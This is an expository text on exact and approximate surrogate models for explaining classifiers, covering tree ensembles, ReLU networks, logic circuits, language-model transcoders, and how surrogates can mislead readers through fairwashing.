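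Manipulated inputs are harder to dismiss as rare, since the person who submits them chooses them. Akkerman and colleagues consider it "of limited practical relevance" to preserve predictions on inputs unlike the data. That may be reasonable for a credit model whose applicants report their circumstances honestly, but a spam filter faces senders who try to find its mistakes. Whenever PINE keeps fewer trees than FIPE, its ensemble must disagree with the original on some inputs, because FIPE keeps the fewest trees that can match the original everywhere. On the spam data, PINE with α at 0.8 kept about half as many trees as FIPE. A sender with access to both ensembles could search for these disagreements with the same kind of solver.

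A user who keeps the original ensemble can still get its label for every input, however rare or manipulated, by sending it the inputs that score above the cut-off and using the pruned ensemble for the rest. Someone who manipulates an input therefore gains nothing from the pruning. More ordinary inputs go to the original ensemble as α rises, about one in 20 when α is 0.05 and four in five when α is 0.8.

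## Exact surrogates for neural networks

A tree ensemble can be pruned exactly because its output is constant within each cell. Many neural networks also divide the inputs into regions, but their output within each region is a linear function of the input. Anyone who has the network's weights can calculate these functions directly. This avoids the problem of students failing to match their teachers and requires no equivalence queries.

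### Linear regions

A hidden unit in a neural network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and passes the total through an activation function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero.

Suppose a lender's network has two inputs, income (I) and debt (D), both in tens of thousands of euros, and two hidden units:

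h₁ = max(0, I − D)

h₂ = max(0, D − 1)

log-odds of repaying = 2h₁ − 3h₂ − 1

The first unit is on when income is above debt, and the second is on when debt is above €10,000. A unit outputs its total when it is on and zero when it is off, so the network reduces to a linear formula for each on/off pattern.

| Income above debt? | Debt above €10,000? | Log-odds of repaying |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 2I − 2D − 1 |
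| yes | yes | 2I − 5D + 2 |
| no | yes | −3D + 2 |
| no | no | −1 |

For an applicant with an income of €30,000 and debts of €15,000, the units equal 1.5 and 0.5, and the log-odds are 3 − 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The formula in the second row gives the same log-odds, 6 − 7.5 + 2 = 0.5, so the probability of repaying is 0.62.

The four formulas and their conditions form an exact surrogate that reproduces both the probabilities and the labels for every possible input. The formulas on both sides of a boundary give the same value there, so either can be used.

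A reader needs the boundaries as well as the weights. Income has a weight of zero in the last two rows, but it still matters to those applicants, because a large enough raise would move them into another region.

The same reasoning works for deeper networks. Once the on/off pattern is fixed, every layer is linear, and a chain of linear functions is itself linear. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, write the class probabilities as

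F(x) = softmax(Wx + b)

where W and b depend only on the pattern. Within one region, the network is therefore identical to a logistic regression, or to its many-class version. They also prove that each region is a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents.

Their method, OpenBox, runs the network on an input, records which units are on, and multiplies the matching weights together to get W and b. This is quick for any single input, even if listing all the regions is infeasible. Chu and colleagues compared OpenBox with LIME on 600 test images from each of two clothing datasets. OpenBox's probabilities equalled the network's on every image, while LIME's differed, greatly so on the harder dataset.

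### Too many regions to read

*Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) shows how quickly regions multiply. In its toy network with two inputs, the two units of the first layer cut the plane into four regions, and the four units of the second layer cut those into 22. The six units have 2⁶ = 64 possible on/off patterns, so most never occur. The number that do occur still grows exponentially with the size of the network, so both groups listed only the regions that contain training records.

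| Data | Source | Hidden units | Possible patterns | Training records | Regions with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial points | Chu and colleagues | 22 | 4.2 million | 20,000 | 266 |
| Boots and bags | Chu and colleagues | 10 | 1,024 | 8,000 | 78 |
| Coats and pullovers | Chu and colleagues | 10 | 1,024 | 8,000 | 23 |
| Concentric circles | Sudjianto and colleagues | 160 | 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ | 1,600 | 530 |
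| Credit risk (FICO) | Sudjianto and colleagues | 160 | 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ | about 7,900 | 7,423 |

On the credit data, almost every applicant has their own region, with its own linear formula. In 98.2% of the regions, all the training records belong to one class. With 35 features, the 7,423 formulas contain about 267,000 numbers, whereas the network has about 6,400. The surrogate is thus more than 40 times the size of the model it is supposed to explain, not counting the boundaries, which take up to 160 inequalities per region.

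The list is also incomplete, because a new applicant may fall into a region that contained no training records. Calculating the formula for that region requires the network, so someone with only the list cannot get a prediction.

Sudjianto and colleagues shortened the list by merging neighbouring regions with similar formulas, but the merged formulas no longer match the network exactly. Chu and colleagues instead trained a second network for each task, constraining its weights to be non-negative and mostly zero. On the boots and bags task, this reduced the number of regions from 78 to three, and test accuracy stayed at 99.9%. However, the constrained network is a new classifier, so its three formulas don't explain the original network's decisions.

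### The same network as a decision tree

The on/off conditions can also serve as the tests of a decision tree. For the lender's network, the tree tests whether income is above debt, then whether debt is above €10,000, and each of its four leaves holds a formula from the table. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, gives the general construction, in which the tree has one level for each hidden unit and the tests for later layers depend on the results of earlier ones. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) proves the equivalence for ReLU networks with a single output. The tests usually compare a threshold with a weighted sum of all the features rather than with a single feature.

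If the lender needs only the labels, and approves when the log-odds are above zero, its tree becomes much simpler. Applicants whose income is no higher than their debt always have log-odds of −1 or less, so the network refuses them all. Two rules cover everybody:

- If debt is at most €10,000, approve when income exceeds debt by more than €5,000.
- If debt is higher, approve when income is above 2.5 times the debt minus €10,000.

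These rules match the network's label for every applicant, but they no longer contain its probabilities.

Aytekin simplifies a tree in a similar way. A network with four hidden units, trained to compute x² for x between −2.5 and 2.5, converts to a tree with 16 leaves. Removing redundant tests reduces these to five, each with a linear formula. These formulas show that the network's output isn't symmetric around zero, although x² is.

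Larger networks can produce enormous trees. Aytekin points out that a first layer of 64 units already produces at least 2⁶⁴ branches, about 18 quintillion, before any simplification. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) present RENTT, a method designed to build exactly equivalent trees with less time and memory. The number of nodes in the full tree still grows exponentially with the number of units, and they warn that the method may struggle with more complex networks and data, such as images. Because the trees may be too complex to understand, they condense them into feature importance scores. These scores are easier to read, but they can't classify inputs in place of the network.

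These exact surrogates require activation functions made of straight pieces. Aytekin's proof formally covers any activation function, but a smooth one counts as having infinitely many pieces, so a single unit would need infinitely many branches. Monke and colleagues approximate smooth functions with straight pieces, so the resulting tree is also approximate. The surrogate can still be exact if the network ends in a softmax or logistic function, because the user can apply that function to the result of the formula in the leaf.

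### Compiling a network into a logical circuit

Another route gives up probabilities and numerical inputs in exchange for a surrogate that a computer can question about every possible input. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, study networks whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose units are step functions, which return 1 if their total reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Every unit is then a logical rule. One of their examples returns 1 when

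1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52

If C is 0, either A or B is enough to reach the threshold. If C is 1, both are needed. The unit therefore returns 1 exactly when at least two of these three statements are true: A is 1, B is 1, C is 0. The weights could change slightly without affecting this rule.

The method converts each unit into a logical circuit and connects the circuits as the units are connected. It then rewrites the result as a sentential decision diagram, a form of circuit that includes ordinary decision diagrams as a special case and can be exponentially smaller. The rewriting is the computationally demanding step, but afterwards a computer can quickly answer many questions that are intractable to answer from the network itself.

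Shi and colleagues tried this on small networks that told two handwritten digits apart in images of 16 × 16 black or white pixels. There are 2²⁵⁶ such images, more than 10⁷⁷. The diagram for a network that separated 0s from 1s with 98.74% accuracy had 5,900 nodes and 28,735 connections. The diagrams for two networks that separated 1s from 2s had 1,298 and 203 nodes.

These diagrams match their networks' labels on all 2²⁵⁶ images. The networks don't output probabilities, because their last unit returns only 0 or 1. Shi and colleagues trained the networks with smooth units and then replaced those with step units, so the diagrams are exact for the converted networks but not for the original trained networks.

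A diagram with thousands of nodes is too big to read, but a computer can extract short answers from it. For one image of a 0, three white pixels guarantee the label "0" whatever the other 253 pixels are. Shi and colleagues used this to build an image that looks like a 1 but contains those three white pixels, and the network classified it as a 0. The diagram also shows which pixels never affect the label and which can push it in only one direction.

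They also measured how many pixels have to be flipped to change a label. The two networks that separated 1s from 2s had similar accuracies, 98.18% and 96.93%, but their averages over all possible images were 11.77 and 3.62 pixels. Almost all of those images are random noise, so the averages for real test digits, 4.47 and 2.61, are more relevant. That gap is smaller but in the same direction.

Even for a single unit, finding the diagram is NP-hard, and in the worst case the diagram's size grows in proportion to 2^(n/2) for n inputs. To handle a unit connected to all 256 pixels, Shi and colleagues truncated its weights to a few digits. With two digits, the unit still separated 0s from 1s with 98.6% accuracy. But each extra digit made the diagram much larger, and with five digits all ten attempts ran out of memory. The diagram exactly matches only the truncated unit, which may label some images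 differently from the original.

### Replacement models for language models

Language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of one), are far too large for any of these conversions, so researchers replace only some of their parts with readable ones. The layers of a typical model contain attention, which moves information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are blocks of ordinary hidden units. A single MLP unit often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to interpret.

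*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced the MLPs of two models from the AI company Anthropic, a small research model with 18 layers and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model at the time. The replacement, called a cross-layer transcoder, has millions of features, many of which respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of Copenhagen. In the largest version for each model, an average of 88 features were active per token for the small model and 235 for Haiku. Training penalises the number of active features and the difference between the transcoder's output and the MLPs' output, but it doesn't force that difference to zero.

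When the transcoder replaced the small model's MLPs, the model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so it left out many easy cases. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still gives the rate of agreement as about 50%.

#### Why the match on one prompt is exact

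To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a "local replacement model" that agrees with the original exactly:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record the output of every MLP, the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) and the factors that rescale the signals between layers.
2. They run the version with the transcoder, but hold the attention patterns and scaling factors at their recorded values.
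3. At every layer and token, they add an error term equal to the MLP's recorded output minus the transcoder's.

Suppose one number in an MLP's output is 5.0 and the features produce 4.2. The error term is 0.8, and adding it to 4.2 gives 5.0. Because every MLP output is corrected this way, the surrogate gives every possible next token the same probability as the original model.

This agreement holds by construction, however good the features are. If they had produced 0, the error term would have been 5.0 and the match would still have been exact. The agreement also covers only one prompt. On another prompt, the MLP might return 3.0 and the features 3.1, and adding the old error term of 0.8 would give 3.9. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) states that the local model behaves identically to the original only on the given input, because the error terms are specific to that input.

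#### How much the error terms carry

In 2025, the largest transcoders had an average reconstruction error, relative to the size of the signal, of about 11.5% for the small model and 21.7% for Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues also measured how much the error terms contribute to a prediction. They draw an attribution graph, whose links show how strongly tokens, features and error terms affect one another and the output. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the small model completes with "DAG", the graph contains paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features that promote their first letters. Error terms have outgoing links but no incoming ones, so nobody can trace where their contribution came from.

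The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that runs from the prompt's tokens through features alone. On one representative prompt it was 0.61, so 39% of the influence began at error terms. The completeness score was 0.80. It is more lenient because it gives partial credit for each important node whose inputs come mostly from features. The method works much less well on some prompts. When a request for malware was written in a mix of capital and lower-case letters, almost every node on the mixed-case words was an error term, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

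The full graph can have millions of links even for a short prompt, so people usually read a pruned graph, which is different from the exact model. In one example, the default pruning cut a graph from 236 nodes to 55 and lowered its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the exact match keeps the unexplained computation inside the surrogate. It cites experiments by Marks and colleagues (2025) with a related method, in which removing the error terms for the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output) severely disrupted the model. Removing the error terms for attention and MLPs did less damage.

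Two later papers show that these scores should be interpreted carefully. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), one type of transcoder had the worst reconstruction error of those compared but the second-best replacement score. It had 452 active features per token, which gave the graph more paths through features but also gave a person more to read. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that a transcoder can imitate each MLP's output well even when the whole replacement model doesn't predict like the original. Tests of a surrogate that has to work on new prompts should therefore compare the whole model's predictions with the original's.

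Like the error terms, the attention patterns are copied from the original run, so the graph can't show why the model attended to one token and not another. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature that responds to tokens following "(b)", but it didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as the correct year, because that step depended on attention.

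## Whether an exact match gives a true explanation

Matching a model's outputs doesn't guarantee a true explanation. For example, the local replacement model for a language model matches the original on its prompt even if its features explain nothing, because the error terms make up the difference. Some explanations depend only on which output the classifier gives for each input, and an exact surrogate gets those right. Others also depend on how the model is written or how common different inputs are, and for those, two exact surrogates can give different explanations.

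### Explanations that depend only on the outputs

*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) defines two kinds of explanation that depend only on a classifier's outputs. An abductive explanation shows why an input got its label. It is a set of the input's feature values that guarantees the label whatever the other features are, and every value in the set is needed for that guarantee. A contrastive explanation shows why the input didn't get another label. It is a set of features that could change the label if their values changed, and every feature in the set is needed for that change.

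Let f be the classifier and v the input to explain. A set S of features guarantees the label if

f(x) = f(v) for every input x that has the same values as v on S

The proof that an exact surrogate g has the same explanations takes two lines:

1. The condition involves the classifier only through its labels, f(x) and f(v).
2. If g(x) = f(x) for every input, replacing f with g changes none of those labels, so S guarantees the label in g exactly when it does in f.

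The same argument applies to the smallest such set, and to the nearest input with a different label if distance is measured the same way for both models. For all of these, it is enough that the models agree on labels. A statement about probabilities, such as how much a smaller debt would raise an applicant's chance of approval, requires the models to agree on probabilities.

A surrogate that disagrees with the classifier on just one input can give false explanations for many others. Suppose a surrogate for the 30-question survey refuses everyone who answers "yes" to question 1 and approves everyone else. The classifier does the same, except that it approves one particular answer sheet with a "yes" to question 1. The models disagree on one sheet in 1.07 billion. The surrogate explains each refusal by saying that a "yes" to question 1 guarantees it, which is false of the classifier for all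 536,870,911 sheets that the classifier refuses. To guarantee a refusal by the classifier, the explanation must also include a second answer that differs from the one on the approved sheet.

Disagreements between the models have less effect on explanations that only need to hold with high probability. Suppose the models agree on the input being explained but disagree on a share ε of all inputs, and a share p of inputs have the feature values used in the explanation. The probability that an input with those values gets the same label as the explained input then differs between the models by at most ε/p, because at worst every disagreement falls among the matching inputs. If the models disagree on 1% of applicants, this probability differs by at most five percentage points when the values match 20% of applicants, but could differ by up to 50 points when they match only 2%.

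If the models agree only on a dataset, the proof covers only guarantees checked on that dataset. Amgoud and colleagues show that a single new record can refute such a guarantee.

### Explanations that depend on how the model is written

People usually explain a tree's decision by reading out the path the input took. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with no job, a past default or high debts. Tree A tests for these in that order and refuses at the first problem it finds. Tree B does the same in the reverse order. Both match the lender's classifier on every input.

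| The applicant's only problem | Path in tree A | Path in tree B |
|---|---|---|
| High debts | has a job, no past default, high debts | high debts |
| No job | no job | low debts, no past default, no job |

Every path in the table is true in the sense that its conditions guarantee a refusal, but not every condition is part of the reason for it. For example, it would be wrong to tell an applicant with high debts that the lender refused them partly because they have a job, even if having a job is one of the conditions on their path.

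Izza and colleagues prove that if any one of m problems is enough for a refusal, every exact tree has a path with m conditions when one would explain the refusal. Whichever feature the tree tests first, one branch ends in a refusal and the other leaves the same task with one fewer feature, so the tree reaches its last refusal only after m tests.

Unnecessary conditions are also common in practice. Izza and colleagues trained trees of depth six or less with a tool meant to produce interpretable trees. The table shows some of their results.

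| Dataset | Paths in the tree | Paths with unnecessary features | Average share of unnecessary features on those paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 22 | 86% | 45% |
| Mushroom | 20 | 80% | 24% |
| Lending | 23 | 73% | 25% |
| Census income (Adult) | 42 | 33% | 25% |
| Letter | 64 | 1% | 20% |

Published trees that other researchers had optimised to be small and accurate also had unnecessary features in 55% to 75% of their paths. In one path, only two of the five conditions were necessary.

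A program can quickly trim a path by dropping each condition in turn and checking whether an input that meets the remaining conditions could reach a leaf with a different label. If none could, the condition was unnecessary. The result is an abductive explanation, though not always the smallest one, which is NP-hard to find even for a tree.

After trimming, both trees give high debts as the only reason for the first applicant's refusal. But if an applicant has high debts and no job, tree A still gives "no job" and tree B gives "high debts". Each is a true and complete reason for the refusal, and which one the applicant is given depends on the order of the tests. The same happens in a rule list when two rules with the same label both apply, since the reader sees only the first one.

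Coefficients can mislead in a similar way when the features are linked. Suppose every applicant either owns a home or rents. A logistic regression with a constant of −1, a weight of 2 for owning and a weight of 0 for renting gives owners log-odds of 1 and renters −1. A second model with a constant of 1 and weights of 0 and −2 gives the same log-odds. Renting seems irrelevant in the first model and owning in the second, but only the difference between the weights, which is 2 in both models, is meaningful.

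#### Importance scores that depend on the tree

Some popular importance scores also depend on the order of a tree's tests. A SHAP score starts from the average output and measures how much the output changes when a feature's value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. When a feature is unknown, the "path-dependent" version for trees averages the outputs of the two branches at each test of that feature, weighting each branch by the share of training records that took it.

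Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a past default or high debts. Of 100 past applicants, 40 had both problems, 40 had neither, ten had only a default and ten had only high debts. The average refusal rate is 0.6. For an applicant with neither problem, a tree that tests defaults first gives these figures:

- Learning first that there is no default lowers the output from 0.6 to 0.2, because ten of the 50 people on that branch had high debts. Learning that debts are low then lowers it to 0.
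- Learning first that debts are low lowers the output from 0.6 to 0.5, because half of all applicants had a default. Learning that there is no default then lowers it to 0.

The score for defaults is the average of −0.4 and −0.5, which is −0.45, and the score for debts is −0.15. A tree that tests debts first swaps the two scores, although it gives every applicant the same label and the two features are interchangeable in the records. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) constructs a similar pair of trees with identical predictions whose scores rank two features differently. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives a pair in which a feature has a positive score in one tree and a negative score in the other.

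*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) argues that a method for scoring how much each input feature contributes to a prediction should give identical scores for any two networks whose outputs are equal for all inputs. It calls this requirement "implementation invariance". Gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as an input changes, meet the requirement. DeepLift and LRP, which pass scores backwards through a network's layers, don't. Applying either of them to a surrogate network may therefore give different scores from applying it to the original, even if the match is exact.

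### Explanations that depend on an assumed population

Several versions of SHAP satisfy implementation invariance but need information that the classifier doesn't contain. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) describes how they differ in their treatment of unknown features. The conditional version averages over the values these features take among members of a population who share the known features. The interventional version draws the unknown features from the population regardless of the known ones. The baseline version takes them from a single reference input.

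For the applicant with neither problem, the conditional and interventional versions both give −0.3 to each feature, whichever tree the user has. Suppose that in another population 10% of people have a past default, 50% have high debts, and the two are unrelated. Both versions give about −0.08 to defaults and −0.48 to debts. The classifier and the applicant are the same, but debts now look about six times as important as defaults. If the user chooses the baseline version, with a reference applicant who has high debts but no default, debts get −1 and defaults get 0.

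The conditional version can give a nonzero score to a feature that has no effect. Suppose the lender refuses people with a past default and ignores debts. Among the original 100 applicants, past defaults and high debts usually go together, so learning that debts are low makes a refusal less likely. The conditional score for debts is −0.15, while the interventional score is 0. A lender who has to report the factors its system actually scored should therefore not rely on the conditional version. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) adds that this version is highly sensitive to sparse data, and *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) finds that strong correlations between features can greatly change its scores.

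Exact agreement preserves these scores if the user applies the same version and the same population to both models. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) makes the same point about its own method, which also needs a diagram of how the inputs affect one another. Invariance applies to two models under one shared setup, and a different setup is supposed to give different scores. The conforming naive Bayes models that returned 0.36, 0.47 and 0.63 for the same incomplete input did not share a setup, because each contained its own population.

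### What goes on inside the classifier

None of these explanations shows which computation the classifier performs. Abductive and contrastive explanations are the same for every program that computes the same function. A path describes the surrogate's own tests. A SHAP score depends on both the function and a population, but a path-dependent SHAP score reflects the surrogate's structure.

For example, a lender's program might add five points to women's scores at one step and subtract them at a later one. No decision depends on sex, so an exact surrogate could leave sex out, and every abductive explanation would too. Only someone who examines the program itself would find that it uses sex. This doesn't affect any applicant's result, but an engineer who plans to edit one of the two steps needs to know about it.

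An exact match shows which features affect the label if it covers every combination of feature values. If sex affects the classifier's label, at least one pair of inputs differs only in sex but gets different labels. An exact surrogate also gives that pair different labels, so it must use sex. A surrogate can use completely different features from the classifier only if the match leaves out some combinations.

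Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that a surrogate with perfect fidelity can still mislead. Their proof uses two features, one acceptable and one prohibited, that are always equal in the data. The classifier returns 1 if the prohibited feature is at least zero, and the surrogate returns 1 if the acceptable one is at least zero, so they agree on every input that can occur. They would disagree if the acceptable feature were 1 and the prohibited one −1, but the data never contain that input. Requiring agreement only on plausible inputs makes exact surrogates much smaller, but it also makes it possible for a surrogate to hide the classifier's use of a prohibited feature.

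### A close match that misled its readers

Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested whether such surrogates deceive people. They recruited 47 law students who knew at least something about how US judges decide on bail. The students marked which of 37 facts about defendants a model should use and which it should leave out. They most often chose to leave out race and gender, and to include previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court.

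The researchers then built a classifier that used race and gender but neither of the popular features. It was a readable set of rules, trained on records of about 32,000 defendants, with 83% accuracy. They fitted three surrogates to it, each also a set of rules. Of the 47 students, 41 took part in the main test. Each saw either the classifier or one surrogate, chosen at random, and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

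| What the student saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with race, gender and the popular features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with none of these features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate with the popular features only | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 9% and 88% is far too wide to be due to chance. The students' written reasons also mainly cited whether race and gender appeared. They made the error even though the instructions had warned them that the explanations showed only correlations.

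The surrogates' fidelities were within two percentage points of each other, so fidelity can't explain the difference in trust. The students took the absence of race from the surrogate as evidence that the classifier didn't use it. That inference would have been sound if the surrogate had matched the classifier on every combination of features. But the surrogate matched it on only 98.2% of test cases, and the classifier did use race. Even a match on every test case wouldn't have ruled out the classifier's use of race.

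The other six students could ask for different views of the classifier, such as its decisions broken down by race. Only one of them trusted the classifier. This group is too small to prove much, but it suggests that readers do better when they can choose what to examine than when someone else chooses the explanation. A fairwashing company would therefore have a strong incentive not to give readers that choice.

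### Large and exact, or small with known errors

An exact surrogate may be too large for anyone to read, like the breast cancer trees that averaged 890 leaves. A person can still follow a single decision by reading one path, but they may need the whole tree to predict how the classifier treats a new kind of applicant or to notice an odd pattern.

The evidence on which explanations people can follow is indirect. Lakkaraju and Bastani cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018), which found that the longer an explanation is, the less accurately people work out its output by hand. *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues, 2024) cites the psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate that people can reason about seven items at once, give or take two. Miller's limit is only a rough guide, because somebody with a tree on paper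 can reread it. The form of a model also matters. When Bastani and colleagues asked 46 graduate students similar questions about an extracted decision tree and a rule list, the students answered more accurately about the tree.

These findings support using a small surrogate and disclosing its errors. Nobody can take in 890 leaves, so a reader will skim some branches and form an impression of the rest. That impression is itself an approximate surrogate, and nobody has measured its errors. With a ten-leaf tree that has a measured fidelity of 96%, the reader at least knows how often the tree differs from the classifier. The user can also choose the trade-off between size and fidelity, since Bastani and colleagues let the tree grow until it is as close to the classifier as the user wants.

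Koriche and colleagues apply the same idea to single decisions. They argue that even the smallest set of features that guarantees a label may be too large to understand. So they limit the number of features and use a solver to find the rule with the fewest errors on sampled inputs, with a probabilistic bound on the rule's error. In their tests, these rules predicted the classifier's labels more precisely than those from Anchors.

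Disclosure has to be detailed to be useful. Suppose the ten-leaf tree disagrees with the classifier on 4% of applicants, and one leaf that receives 10% of applicants disagrees on about 30% of them. That leaf accounts for three of the four percentage points, and the other nine match the classifier about 99% of the time. A reader needs these separate figures to know to rely on most of the tree and ignore one leaf, because the overall agreement rate of 96% doesn't show where the disagreements are. Disagreements can also be concentrated in particular groups of people, so the developer should report them by race, sex and age as well.

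An error rate, however detailed, cannot support a claim that the classifier never does something, and this is the best argument for exactness. A disclosed disagreement of 1.8% would not have shown the law students that the classifier used race. An exact tree can show whether it did, even if nobody reads the tree. A program checks, for each pair of leaves with different labels, whether two inputs that differ only in race could reach them. If no such inputs exist, race never changes the label; otherwise, the program can print the two inputs. A program can also trim a path or find the nearest approved application, giving an answer of a line or two from a huge model.

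On this view, the model can be long as long as the answer is short. The view's weakness is that a short exact answer may not exist. If it doesn't, an applicant may learn more from being told two features that lead to a refusal 95% of the time, provided that the lender gives the percentage.

The two kinds of surrogate can also work together. Someone might conclude from a small tree that the classifier refuses everyone with high debts and no savings, then check that claim against an exact surrogate. The check either confirms the claim for every input or finds an applicant with high debts and no savings whom the classifier approves. For a tree ensemble, a solver can often run the same check directly on the ensemble, without an exact surrogate. Koriche and colleagues note that solvers often find guaranteed explanations for random forests quickly, although the problem is intractable in theory.
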